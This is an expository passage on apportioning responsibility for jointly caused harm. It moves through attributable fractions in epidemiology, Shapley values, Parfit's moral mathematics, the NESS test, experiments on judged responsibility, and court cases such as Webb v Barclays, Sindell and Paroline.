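Fractions can also sum to the wrong total when there is no interaction to count twice. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that no person has together. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples it. The usual formula, applied to one exposure at a time, gives fractions of 16.7% and 37.5%, which sum to 54.2%, but the two exposures together account for only about 44%. The error arises because the formula treats everyone without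 the given exposure as being at the lowest risk, including those with the other exposure. Comparing the actual population with the same population without one of the exposures gives fractions of 11.1% and 33.3%, which sum to the right figure. Such errors are worth checking for before applying any rule for dividing interactions.

For factors that interact, Eide and Gefeller proposed two measures in 1995. The first, the sequential attributable fraction, is the further reduction in disease from removing a factor after certain others have been removed. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, report one of Eide and Gefeller's examples, in which smoking alone accounts for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and dust at work together account for 51.2%. If smoking is removed first, dust's share is the remaining 10.0%. The shares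 add up to the joint total, but dust's share would be different if it were removed first. The second measure, the average attributable fraction, avoids this dependence on order by taking the mean over all possible orders, so it is a Shapley value.

The oral cancer deaths that Lee and Wu studied illustrate the Shapley value. If smoking is counted first, it gets 46.8% of the deaths and betel quid gets 18.5%. If betel quid is counted first, it gets 45.6% and smoking gets 19.7%. The averages, about 33.3% for smoking and 32.1% for betel quid, sum to the 65.3% that the two habits account for together and split the 27.1% interaction equally. The remaining 34.7% of the deaths are attributed to neither habit, so a complete rule here divides only the part of the disease that the listed factors caused.

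In the stroke estimates of Ferguson and colleagues, unlike in the simple examples, one risk factor can cause another. Inactivity raises the risk of stroke both directly and by contributing to high blood pressure. Including such indirect effects in the calculation raises inactivity's average fraction from 16.5% to 19.5% and lowers that of high blood pressure from 23.8% to 23.0%. All ten factors together account for 88.6% either way. The individual fractions change because the two calculations define removing a factor differently, and so use different harm functions.

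Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend heavily on assumptions of this kind. The diagram of which factors affect which must be correct, with no common causes missing, and they stress the method more than the numbers. They also point out that removing a bad diet is not well defined, because many diets earn a healthy score and each might prevent a different number of strokes.

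To estimate how many strokes a programme would prevent, a health ministry needs the but-for figure if it will run only that programme. If it plans several in succession, it needs the sequential fractions in the planned order, which is the use that *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* suggests for them. The average fraction over all orders doesn't measure what any actual programme would prevent. It is suited to dividing responsibility for strokes that have already happened, but only for people who accept the equal split.

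## Philosophical cases and experiments on shared responsibility

The Shapley value and its rivals all assume that a joint result can sensibly be divided into shares. Parfit (1984) argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people deciding how to act should not think in shares. The "share-of-the-total view", his name for the idea that each member of a group produces an equal part of what the group achieves, is the first of five mistakes in moral mathematics that he lists. His best-known examples involve saving lives, but the same arithmetic applies to harm.

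### The rescue missions

In the First Rescue Mission, floodwater is rising around a hundred trapped miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform. Five people are available, but one of them could instead save ten other lives alone elsewhere. On the share-of-the-total view, if all five stand on the platform, each saves 20 lives, so this person should apparently join the others rather than save the ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so joining them saves no one and the ten die.

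Parfit considers a repair that subtracts from a newcomer's share whatever the newcomer takes away from the others' shares. Four rescuers would have had 25 lives each. The fifth gets a share of 20 but reduces each of the other four shares by 5, or 20 in total. The newcomer's credit is therefore 20 − 20 = 0, and saving the ten is clearly better.

The Second Rescue Mission is a counterexample to the repaired view. In this case only four people are available, the lift needs all of them, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. That person's share of the hundred is 25 and nobody else's share falls, so the repaired view implies that this person should leave to save the fifty, even though the hundred would then die. Getting the right answer requires also adding the 75 lives by which this person raises the others' shares, which brings the credit to 100. This total is the person's but-for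 contribution rather than a share, and each of the four has a but-for contribution of 100. Parfit accepts this because each rescuer does save a hundred people, with the others' help.

The Shapley value gives the same bad advice as the share-of-the-total view if the rescuer uses it to choose between the two acts:

| | Lives saved in total | Rescuer's Shapley value | Rescuer's but-for contribution |
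|---|---|---|---|
| First mission, joins | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| First mission, goes elsewhere | 110 | 10 | 10 |
| Second mission, joins | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Second mission, goes elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In both missions, the option with the higher Shapley value saves fewer people. The but-for contribution always ranks one person's options correctly when the others' behavior is fixed, because it subtracts the same number (the total if this person did nothing) from each option's total. Parfit's cases therefore count against using any complete rule to decide what to do, but not against using one to divide a bill afterwards, when nobody's choice depends on the answer.

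### Harms that no single act makes worse

The but-for standard has trouble with overdetermined harms. In Parfit's Case One, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, so by the but-for standard neither harms the victim. Parfit wanted to keep that standard without concluding that the two gunmen did nothing wrong, so he added the principle that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

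To decide which acts belong to the set, Parfit counts only those of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. In Case One that group is X and Y. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but that group is larger than necessary because Astaire had nothing to do with the harm.

In another of Parfit's cases, X poisons someone, and Y then saves a third person in a way that unavoidably kills the dying victim, immediately and painlessly. Y would not have acted if X had not used the poison, so the smallest group is X alone. He concludes that X is the real murderer, although Y killed the victim.

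The definition does not identify a single group when several are equally small. In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform although four would be enough. Any two of them could have prevented the rescue by stepping off, so there are ten smallest groups. If ten people cause a harm that needs six, there are 252 such groups. Parfit noticed this problem. Even a solution would only determine who belongs to the group, not how much of the result to attribute to each member.

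Four years later, Parfit (1988) withdrew the principle in *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft. He argues there that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. He distinguishes what a person should do given all the facts from what they should do given the available evidence. If the two gunmen didn't know about each other, each had good reason to believe that he was ending a life, which is enough to make each act wrong in the ordinary sense. If they had agreed to shoot, each acted wrongly earlier, by making an agreement that made the other's shot more likely.

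In the remaining case, they made no agreement and each was certain that the other would shoot. The draft appeals to their motives, such as a wish to shield each other from responsibility, and concedes that whether they deserve blame depends on the details. This seems the weakest part of the argument, since many people would condemn both gunmen without asking about the details. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter*, finds the original chapter inconsistent on the underlying question of whether taking part in a joint effort matters morally when it makes no difference.

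The draft also asks whether it matters if the other contributors are people. A torturer's nephew presses a button that makes each victim's pain imperceptibly worse, on a machine that either other torturers or a flash of lightning has already half primed. According to Parfit, the nephew's act is equally wrong either way. But a rule for dividing harm must distinguish the two cases, because other torturers are contributors with shares of their own, whereas lightning would normally be part of the baseline. Unless the effects are additive, the nephew's Shapley value depends on which of them primed the machine.

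The other mistakes Parfit identifies involve ignoring very small effects and chances. In his example, a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that supplies a thousand thirsty men in a desert. Each pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint, too little to notice, but the men together still receive a whole pint. Similarly, if a vote has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an election that affects two hundred million people, its expected benefit is twice the average benefit per person. A tiny but-for contribution is therefore not a reason to ignore an act. The water case is easy to apportion because the pints add up, at least until the cart is full.

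### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Lawyers and philosophers also use the NESS test to handle overdetermination. The test counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the harm. The legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

In *Degrees of Causation*, Braham and van Hees (2009) describe three walkers who lift a fallen tree off an injured jogger. Two would have been enough, so no walker passes the but-for test. But any two of them form a sufficient set in which both are necessary, and each walker belongs to two such sets. All three therefore helped to cause the rescue. By the same reasoning, if ten people contribute to a harm that needed only six, all ten are causes of it.

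The test only determines whether an act was a cause, but Braham and van Hees use it to measure each act's share. For each act, they count the sufficient sets that would stop being sufficient without it, then divide by the sum of these counts for all the acts. The resulting shares add up to 1. This measure closely resembles the normalized Banzhaf index, applied only to acts that people actually performed.

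Braham and van Hees first consider a stricter version that counts only minimal sets, in which every act is necessary. Suppose a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote for it. Member 1 belongs to one minimal set (alone), while each of the others belongs to three. Member 1 therefore gets the smallest share under the strict count, even though member 1 can pass the proposal alone and the others can pass it only with three votes. They reject the strict count for that reason. Their preferred version counts every set in which a member's vote is necessary. There are 11 such sets for member 1 (alone, with any one of the others, or with any two) and 3 for each of the others.

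| Rule | Member 1 | Each other member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal sets only | 1/13 | 3/13 | 1 |
| Braham and van Hees | 11/23 | 3/23 | 1 |
| Shapley | 3/5 | 1/10 | 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | 1/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The last row applies Chockler and Halpern's rule, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed to make a vote decisive. For every member of this committee, k is 2. Member 1 becomes decisive if two of the others switch, and any other member becomes decisive if member 1 and one more switch. So the rule gives every member 1/3, even though member 1 has more power. Braham and van Hees observe that the rule measures the extent to which there are other causes, not an act's share in producing the outcome.

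*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) assigns each voter in a 1,001–0 victory a degree of responsibility of 1/501. The degree also depends on which alternatives count as possible. In one of the paper's examples, one voter casts eight votes as a block and a second voter casts fewer, both for the winning side. If the first voter could have split the block 4–4, that one change would have made the second voter decisive, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. This holds even if the first voter has 1,000 votes and the second has only one. If splitting is impossible, the second voter can never be decisive.

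Braham and van Hees also consider the Shapley value, and reject it mainly because of the additivity axiom. They argue that combining two situations creates a new causal structure, and that there is no reason its shares should be the sums of the shares in the original two. This is a fair objection to Shapley's proof, but it doesn't apply to Young's, which derives the same rule without additivity.

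Braham and van Hees's measure, like the Shapley value, depends on how one counts acts. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one toxin would have killed the fish. Each firm's share is 1/3. If firm 1 buys firm 3's business and continues its dumping, counting by firm gives the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the river contains the same toxins. Braham and van Hees find this counterintuitive, so they count each toxin as a separate act and add up each firm's shares, which gives firm 1 a share of 2/3.

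They treat quantities similarly. Suppose one firm dumps 2 litres of a toxin, another dumps half a litre, and 1 litre is enough to kill the fish. The waste counts as five half-litre acts, so the firms' shares are 4/5 and 1/5, the same as their proportional shares. The smaller firm is responsible for a fifth of the harm even though it could not have killed the fish alone or saved them by stopping.

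None of these counts shows which of two sufficient acts did the damage. Suppose X poisons someone, and Y, acting independently, shoots the victim dead before the poison takes effect. The victim would have died with either act or both, as when two people shoot at once, so the harm function is the same in both cases and the Shapley value gives X and Y half each. Yet the poison contributed nothing to this death. Attributing the whole death to Y requires facts about how it came about, which v(S) doesn't contain. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows that a definition he had earlier proposed with Joost Vennekens amounts to Wright's test combined with a requirement that the cause make a difference. One can use definitions like this to identify which acts were causes before calculating shares.

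### Whether causation has degrees

Wright holds that an act either was a cause of the injury or was not, so he does not think his test leads to a measure. In his view, the percentages that courts assign compare how responsible the parties were, not how much each of them caused. Braham and van Hees agree that any single causal claim is all or nothing, like pregnancy. But they argue that an act can be necessary in many sufficient sets or in few, and that these sets can be counted even though membership of each has no degrees.

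Alex Kaiserman defends partial contribution differently. He holds that events cause an effect collectively, and that each can contribute more or less to the causing. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, describe his view with the example of Alice and Bob, who together surround a tree. Neither surrounds it more than the other, because neither surrounds it alone, but Alice may contribute more to the surrounding. If Kaiserman is right, a court could coherently limit what a defendant pays according to how much that defendant contributed.

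The degree to which each cause contributed is hard to measure. Kaiserman considers how close each cause came to being sufficient for the effect, while others consider how close it came to being necessary. Baron and colleagues compare the two approaches using a forest fire started by lightning. Lightning came much closer to being sufficient, since forests always contain oxygen but rarely burn, while oxygen was more necessary, since a careless smoker might have started the fire without lightning. The two approaches resemble the stand-alone and but-for contributions, and they disagree here for a similar reason. Baron and colleagues list at least five other measures, including closeness in time and the amount of energy transferred.

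They conclude that causation has no degrees and doesn't need them, because whatever makes someone "more of a cause", such as greater necessity or greater negligence, can justify a larger share of responsibility directly. They also argue that no single measure of contribution would be enough. Suppose one author of a paper had the idea, another spent the most hours on it and a third wrote most of the words. Each comes first on one measure, so who contributed most depends on what kind of contribution matters.

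The case for giving up degrees of causation is persuasive for events such as a death or a war, but it helps less with harms that have a size. Baron and colleagues suggest asking how much of the pollution X caused instead of how much X caused the pollution. In their example, one person's ten litres of toxin all reach a lake, while all but a drop of another's evaporates. The answer is obvious there because the effects are additive. When harm is the square of the total, 22 of the 36 units of harm exist only because the contributors acted together, and giving up degrees of causation does not settle how much of that each one caused.

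### Whether responsibility must sum to 100%

Suppose two people plan and carry out a fraud that neither could have managed alone, and the victim loses $100,000. Each seems fully responsible for the fraud. If responsibility were a fixed quantity divided among the participants, a gang could halve each member's guilt by doubling its membership. Braham and van Hees require causal shares to sum to 1 but explicitly exempt responsibility from this requirement, because a person whose act was only part of the cause may still be fully responsible. Parfit gives a parallel case for good deeds, in which four rescuers are each credited with saving the same hundred lives.

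The victim's loss is different, because $100,000 is enough to repair it, and paying that sum twice would leave the victim with a profit. So the payments have to add up to the loss, whatever one thinks about guilt. One can consistently hold that both fraudsters are fully responsible and that each should end up paying half. Both could also owe the victim the whole amount until one of them pays, as in many legal systems.

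Whether the payment should be divided according to causal contribution remains in dispute. Braham and van Hees describe a junior officer who orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have countermanded the order, stays silent. Their measure gives the two officers equal shares, but they regard the senior officer as clearly more responsible. A person can even be to blame without contributing at all. Three members with 35, 20 and 15 votes support a harmful proposal that needs 51 to pass. The first two have enough votes together, but neither reaches 51 with only the third, so the third member's vote was not a cause. Braham and van Hees say that one could still blame this member, since only luck in how the others voted made the vote irrelevant.

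A complete rule is therefore appropriate when there is a fixed sum to divide. Reading its output as a measure of guilt would imply that each member of a large group is nearly innocent, a conclusion the mathematics does not support.

### Credit for charitable donations

The same disagreement arose among effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. They usually measure impact by asking what would have happened without a donation. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that this measure gives strange results when several parties are involved, and that the Shapley value does better. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* made a similar case. Delivering a bed net takes several parties besides the donor, and if each claims the whole benefit, the claims add up to far more than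 the good done. The post calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach to cooperation, which overstates what the axioms prove.

The best argument for this position concerns decisions as well as credit. Suppose two donors are jointly funding a project that saves 30 lives and needs both of them, and each could instead fund a separate project that saves 20. If only one leaves, the joint project fails and the total falls from 30 to 20, so donors who compare but-for contributions would both stay. The Shapley value of staying is 15, which is less than the 20 from leaving, so donors who follow Shapley values would both leave and save 40. Parfit calls this kind of situation a lower peak, because neither person can improve the outcome alone but the two together can.

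However, the advice works only if both donors follow it. A donor who leaves because 20 is more than 15, while the other stays, causes ten additional deaths. The two could avoid this by talking and comparing their joint options, 30 lives or 40. They would then be choosing as a single agent, for whom the Shapley value and the but-for contribution are identical. The benefit here comes from coordination, and the Shapley value is at best a substitute for it.

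Critics also deny that overlapping claims are a mistake. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* describes a debater who wins with the votes of two of three judges. The debater and those two judges are each counterfactually responsible for the victory, so three people can each claim the whole win. The essay cites Parfit's Second Rescue Mission to argue that a donor whose gift was needed to save a life did save a whole life, even if others did too. A charity's estimate of what a donation achieves may be wrong because other donors would have filled the gap or because the project needs further money that may not come. The remedy is to estimate better what would happen without the donation, rather than to divide the wrong figure among more people.

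That estimate can be difficult when benefits arrive in steps. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object to charity assessments that assume benefits grow smoothly with the size of a programme. If a clinic opens only when donations reach a threshold, most gifts change nothing, and a donor rarely knows whether theirs will be the one that makes the difference. The Shapley value is useful here for a reason other than fairness. For identical acts, it equals the expected but-for contribution of someone who considers every possible number of other participants equally likely. If there are ten possible participants and six are needed for a result worth 100, the chance that exactly five others take part is 1/10, so the expected contribution is 10. But donors usually know something about what others will give, and they should use that knowledge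 instead of assuming equal odds.

### What people say when asked to judge

Psychologists have asked people how much each contributor caused or how responsible each one was. Baron and colleagues review studies in which participants rated causal statements on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In two of them, from 2017 and 2019, ratings in the middle of the scale were about as common as ratings at the ends. The middling ratings could mean that people think of causation as a matter of degree, or they could express uncertainty about whether something was a cause at all. Baron and colleagues see some support for the second reading in a 2022 study by O'Neill and others, which found that people were less confident in their middling ratings than in their extreme ones. However, people might also feel less sure of a middling number because it is harder to choose.

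Experiments with groups test the formulas more directly. In *Spreading the Blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had participants play repeated rounds of a game in which they and three other players counted triangles in complicated diagrams. After each round, participants assigned each player responsibility for the group's result. The rule for combining individual answers into that result differed across three conditions. Judgments changed with the rule, so people were not simply rating how well each player had counted. Of the models compared, Chockler and Halpern's fitted the judgments best.

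Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, found this model incomplete. They distinguished how close a player came to making a difference to the actual result from how important the player seemed to the group before anyone acted. They varied both in a new experiment, and the results supported a model in which both affect judged responsibility.

If a team needs player A and at least one of B and C to succeed, and all three do, then A was decisive, and B and C would each have been decisive if the other had failed. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility are therefore 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. A is twice as responsible as B by the first measure and four times as responsible by the second. Experiments can help in choosing a formula by showing which ratio is closer to what people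 think. But even if people's judgments fit Chockler and Halpern's degrees well, that wouldn't settle how to divide a prize, because the degrees sum to 2.

The percentages of responsibility that people assign don't reliably add up to 100. *Responsibility Is Divisible by Two, But Not by Three or Four* (Teigen and Brun, 2011) reports that participants' percentages added up to roughly 100 when two people were involved, but to more than that for larger groups. This fits the view that responsibility is not a fixed quantity, but it could also mean that people judge each person separately and lose track of the total. In either case, a court that collected such percentages would have to rescale them before using them to divide damages.

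De Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, avoided this problem by asking participants to divide money. Participants with no stake in the outcome saw what each combination of three other people could earn, then recommended how to split the three people's joint gain. The recommendations varied considerably but generally resembled a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division. Such a mixture satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity but not the null player axiom. With an even mixture, for example, someone who added nothing to a gain of 90 would receive 15.

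This is the most direct evidence on whether people accept the Shapley axioms, and it supports them only in part. The experiment dealt only with gains, so it does not show that the null player axiom is wrong for harms. Judgments like these can show whether the people who have to live with a rule are likely to find it fair, and that people mean different things by "responsible" in different tasks. They cannot establish how much harm would have occurred without an act, and even if people agreed on how to split an interaction, that would still be a value judgment.

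The groups in these experiments were also much smaller than the number of people who emit carbon dioxide. Parfit warned that both ordinary moral thinking and natural emotions go wrong with very small and very large numbers. His example was tiny risks, which some people fear too much and refuse to fly, while others fear them too little and don't wear seat belts. Judgments about three or four players may therefore be a poor guide to judging one act among a billion.

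## How courts and statutes divide a jointly caused loss

Judges have to award an injured person a definite sum even when they can't tell how much of the injury each defendant caused. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence and nuisance, they can often set the victim's award before anyone decides how much each defendant will pay.

### Compensating the victim first

An injury is divisible if there is a reasonable basis for attributing a particular part of it to one wrongdoer or group of wrongdoers. If one driver breaks a pedestrian's arm and another driver later breaks her leg, each pays for the fracture they caused. A death from two simultaneous blows is indivisible.

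For indivisible injuries, many legal systems impose joint and several liability. The victim can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, and a wrongdoer who pays more than its share can claim contribution from the others. Ferey and Dehez contrast this with several liability, under which each wrongdoer owes the victim only its own share, and with joint liability in the strict sense, under which whoever pays has no claim against the rest. Of the three rules, only the last never requires the loss to be divided into shares.

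In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an English case, Mrs Webb had a leg weakened by childhood polio and fell on a badly maintained forecourt at the bank where she worked. A hospital trust then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated above the knee, and she agreed. The bank settled her entire claim for £165,953 and then tried to recover part of the money from the trust. The Court of Appeal had to divide the loss between the bank and the trust, but Mrs Webb never had to prove either one's share.

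Shares also matter when a defendant can't pay. Suppose three firms are responsible for 50, 30 and 20 of a loss of 100, and the third goes bankrupt. The victim recovers only 80 under several liability, but still gets the full 100 under joint and several liability. If the two solvent firms split the missing 20 in the ratio 50 to 30, they pay 62.5 and 37.5, although neither has done any more harm.

Mesothelioma is a cancer caused by asbestos, and when a victim worked with asbestos for several employers, nobody can tell whose asbestos caused the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (May 2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that each negligent employer owed only a share of the damages matching its contribution to the risk. Many former employers had gone out of business, so victims stood to lose much of their compensation. Parliament therefore reversed the rule in July through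 the Compensation Act 2006, which made each negligent employer liable for the whole loss and left the employers to divide it among themselves, normally by length of exposure.

The medical evidence did not change between May and July. Case law is good evidence that a rule is workable and that people accept it, but judges and legislators also choose rules according to who can pay, what the parties can prove and which conduct the rules should deter. A court's division of a loss is therefore only weak evidence that the parties caused it in those proportions.

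### When one wrong makes a later one possible

Ferey and Dehez use the term sequential liability games for cases like *Webb*, in which a later wrong adds damage that could not have occurred without an earlier one. Suppose a first wrong causes a loss of 60, and a second, possible only after the first, adds 40. Then v({1}) = 60, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 100. The first wrongdoer adds 60 when counted first and 100 when counted last, for an average of 80. The second adds 0 or 40, for an average of 20. Under the Shapley value, the first wrongdoer therefore pays for all the initial damage and half of the later damage.

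The later damage would not have happened without both wrongs, so the first wrongdoer helped to cause it too. Charging each wrongdoer only for the damage it directly inflicted, 60 and 40, might seem simpler, but it leaves out that contribution.

For sequential cases, Ferey and Dehez derive the Shapley shares from three conditions. The payments must add up to the loss, someone who does no immediate damage must pay the same as the next wrongdoer in the sequence, and nobody's payment may depend on damage done before they acted. In an example where the first wrong does 60 of damage and the second adds 40, the two wrongdoers would split the 40 equally if the first wrong had done no damage by itself. The second wrongdoer's payment cannot depend on the initial 60, so the second still pays 20 and the first pays 80.

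The second condition is easy to defend, because what a surgeon owes for a botched operation shouldn't rise just because the patient's original accident was worse. It also excludes some plausible rules, including one that subtracts the same amount from every but-for contribution so that the bills add up to the total damage. If three successive wrongs do damage of 60, 30 and 30, the but-for contributions are 120, 60 and 30, and the bills become 90, 30 and 0. If the second wrong had done only 15, the third wrongdoer's bill would rise from 0 to 5, even though the third wrong did the same damage as before.

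### Fault and the two steps of the Restatement

Courts can split the later damage unequally when there is a reason to treat the wrongdoers differently, as there was in *Webb*. The judges valued the injury from the fall at £53,945 and the additional loss from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay all of the first amount. The judges held the bank 25% responsible for the additional loss, because its negligence had brought Mrs Webb to the doctors, and the trust 75% responsible, because the doctors' negligence had much more to do with the amputation.

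| Rule | Bank | Trust | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage each directly inflicted | £53,945 | £112,008 | £165,953 |
| But-for contribution | £165,953 | £112,008 | £277,961 |
| Shapley value | £109,949 | £56,004 | £165,953 |
| The court's division | £81,947 | £84,006 | £165,953 |
| 25% and 75% of the whole loss | £41,488 | £124,465 | £165,953 |

As Ferey and Dehez point out, the court's division is a weighted Shapley value with weights of 25 and 75. The weights represent fault, and the harm function represents causation.

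The American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars, recommends the same procedure in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential guide to US law. It recommends first dividing the damage into parts according to which wrongdoers caused each part, then assigning percentages of responsibility for each part. In one of its examples, a driver hits a guardrail, and a defective door latch lets a passenger fall out of the car. The jury first estimates the injuries the passenger would have suffered if the door had stayed shut, for which only the driver pays. It then divides responsibility for the additional injury between the driver and the car's manufacturer.

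The last row of the table shows why the Restatement warns against dividing the whole loss in one step. Applying the percentages from *Webb* to the whole loss would have made the trust pay £124,465, although its advice added only £112,008. The bank would have paid less than the cost of the fall alone.

With three or more wrongdoers, the Restatement matches the weighted Shapley value less closely than Ferey and Dehez suggest. The weighted value uses one set of weights throughout, whereas a jury following the Restatement can choose new percentages for each part of the loss. If the losses are again 60, 30 and 30, and the jury splits the second equally between the first two wrongdoers and divides the third 10%, 60% and 30%, the three owe 78, 33 and 9. Weights of about 25, 45 and 30 would produce the same amounts, but the jury never used them. Contrary to Ferey and Dehez's claim, then, one can't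 always infer from a court's award how responsible the judge or jury thought each party was.

Courts also disagree about whether to split the later damage. In one American case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a ship's crew negligently started a fire, and the dock's operator negligently sent the ship away before the fire was out. The court made the operator pay for all of the later damage. The Restatement's commentators objected that this damage would not have happened without the crew's negligence. Both positions fall within the core's limits on what each group should pay, so the choice between them depends on a judgement about fault.

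Deterrence can require payments that add up to more than the loss, which no complete rule allows. According to the economic research that Ferey and Dehez cite, it may sometimes be best for the first wrongdoer in the 60-and-40 example to pay 100 and the second to pay 40. Each would then pay its but-for contribution, which is all the damage it could have prevented. If both payments went to the victim, she would receive 140 for a loss of 100. As a compromise, Ferey and Dehez suggest choosing whichever division in the core creates the best incentives.

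### Losses that either wrong would have caused

In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) discuss cases in which the but-for test would excuse everyone. In an example from the Restatement, two campers negligently let their fires escape, and the fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each camper's negligence is a cause under both the Restatement and the NESS test, and the Shapley value assigns each camper half of the loss.

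In another of the Restatement's examples, three people lean on a parked car at a mountain lookout and send it over the edge, although any two of them would have been enough. Each person's Shapley share is a third of the loss.

Most judges would probably reach these equal splits without a formula. The *Principles of European Tort Law*, model rules written by legal scholars, presumes equal shares when several activities probably contributed to a loss but none caused all of it or any identifiable part. French law also divides the loss equally when neither fault nor causal role provides a basis for dividing it, according to the economist Bruno Deffains in his preface to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez.

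Sometimes the competing cause is an accident rather than another wrongdoer. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance high on a bridge, grabbed a power company's exposed wires as he fell, and was electrocuted. The judges reasoned that the fall would have killed or seriously injured him anyway, so the company owed at most the difference between the harm he suffered and the harm the fall alone would have caused. That difference might be small, given how short or painful his life would have been after the fall, even though the company was just as careless as it would have been if he had been standing safely when he touched the wires.

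### Dividing a cartel's bill

Under a 2014 European Union directive, customers of a price-fixing cartel can generally claim their whole loss from any member. The member that pays can then recover money from the others according to their relative responsibility for the harm. The directive's preamble mentions turnover, market share and role in the cartel as possible criteria and leaves the choice to national law.

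Napel and Welter's Shapley calculation gives relative responsibility a causal meaning. In their three-firm example, if the overcharge on firm 1's product cost customers €10 million and they collected it all from firm 3, that firm could recover €4.60 million from firm 1 and €4.47 million from firm 2, and would bear €0.93 million itself. If the loss were divided by sales, firm 3 would bear €4.70 million. But sales figures are much easier to prove. A court using the Shapley shares would have to rely on a market model for the prices that each smaller cartel would have charged, and the firms would have strong reason to dispute that model.

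The directive also deliberately departs from causal shares. A firm that reports the cartel and receives immunity from fines normally has to compensate only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. Other victims can claim from it only if they can't get full compensation from the other cartel members. Legislators limited the firm's liability to encourage confessions, although confessing doesn't reduce the harm the firm caused.

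In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that an antitrust defendant has no right under federal law to contribution from others who took part in the violation. Because federal law also triples antitrust damages, one member of a cartel may have to pay three times the customers' entire loss while the other members pay nothing.

### When nobody knows whose product did the harm

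Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Sindell later developed a bladder tumour and blamed the drug. Around 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court allowed her case to proceed if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. If she won, each company would owe a proportion of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

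This rule, market-share liability, divides the loss among several companies even though the harm to Sindell may not have been joint, since one company's pills may have done all of it. Each company's market share serves as the probability that it was the culprit. Deffains describes the resulting errors for two possible culprits and a loss of 100. If each pays 50, the innocent one pays 50 for harm it didn't cause, and the culprit pays only half of what it owes.

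The errors can cancel out over many cases. Suppose 1,000 women each suffer a loss of $100,000, and one company sold 20% of the pills. It probably caused about 200 of the injuries, with losses totaling $20 million, and paying 20% of all 1,000 claims would also cost it $20 million. The calculation works because the women's losses can be added together. It also assumes that all the pills were equally dangerous and that the market shares describe the pills these women's mothers bought.

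Courts have since disagreed about what a company is paying for. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court limited each DES maker to its own market share, so the victims bear the loss when other makers are bankrupt or missing. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court used shares of the national market and made companies pay even if they could prove they hadn't made the plaintiff's pills. That rule makes sense only if a company is paying for the risk it created for the public rather than for the particular plaintiff's injury.

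### One offender among thousands

Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing images of child sexual abuse, including two of a woman known in court as Amy. Thousands of other people had obtained images of her. She put her losses, mainly lost income and the cost of treatment, at about $3.4 million. Federal law required offenders to pay restitution for the full amount of their victims' losses. The trial judge ordered Paroline to pay nothing, because prosecutors hadn't shown which losses he had caused. An appeals court then held him liable for all of her losses.

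The Supreme Court rejected both answers in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), by five votes to four. Justice Kennedy accepted that nobody could show that Amy's losses would have been smaller without Paroline, but he reasoned that a strict but-for test would excuse every possessor and leave Amy with nothing. He held that judges should order an amount that fit the offender's relative role in causing the losses and was neither severe nor token. As rough guidance, he suggested they consider how many other offenders had contributed, how many of them courts were likely to convict, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had distributed them or helped to produce them.

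His opinion doesn't settle how to count the contributors, which can greatly change the result. If 10,000 people contributed equally to a loss of $3.4 million, each share would be $340. If courts convicted only 200 of them, the victim would receive $68,000, or 2% of her losses. Dividing the whole loss among those 200 would compensate her in full at $17,000 each, but they would be paying for harm done by people the police never found.

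Chief Justice Roberts wrote in dissent that the statute gave judges no way to calculate Paroline's part of the losses, so any figure would be arbitrary. Justice Sotomayor would have protected the victim without dividing the losses, by holding Paroline liable for the entire amount and setting a payment schedule based on what he could afford.

In 2018, Congress kept the relative-role standard but set a minimum of $3,000 for each defendant in such cases. It capped a victim's total recovery at her losses and let victims choose a single $35,000 payment from a federal fund. The minimum makes claims easier to bring and gives victims a meaningful amount, but it does not measure anyone's contribution. If 10,000 people had contributed equally to Amy's losses, $3,000 would be nearly nine times each person's share.

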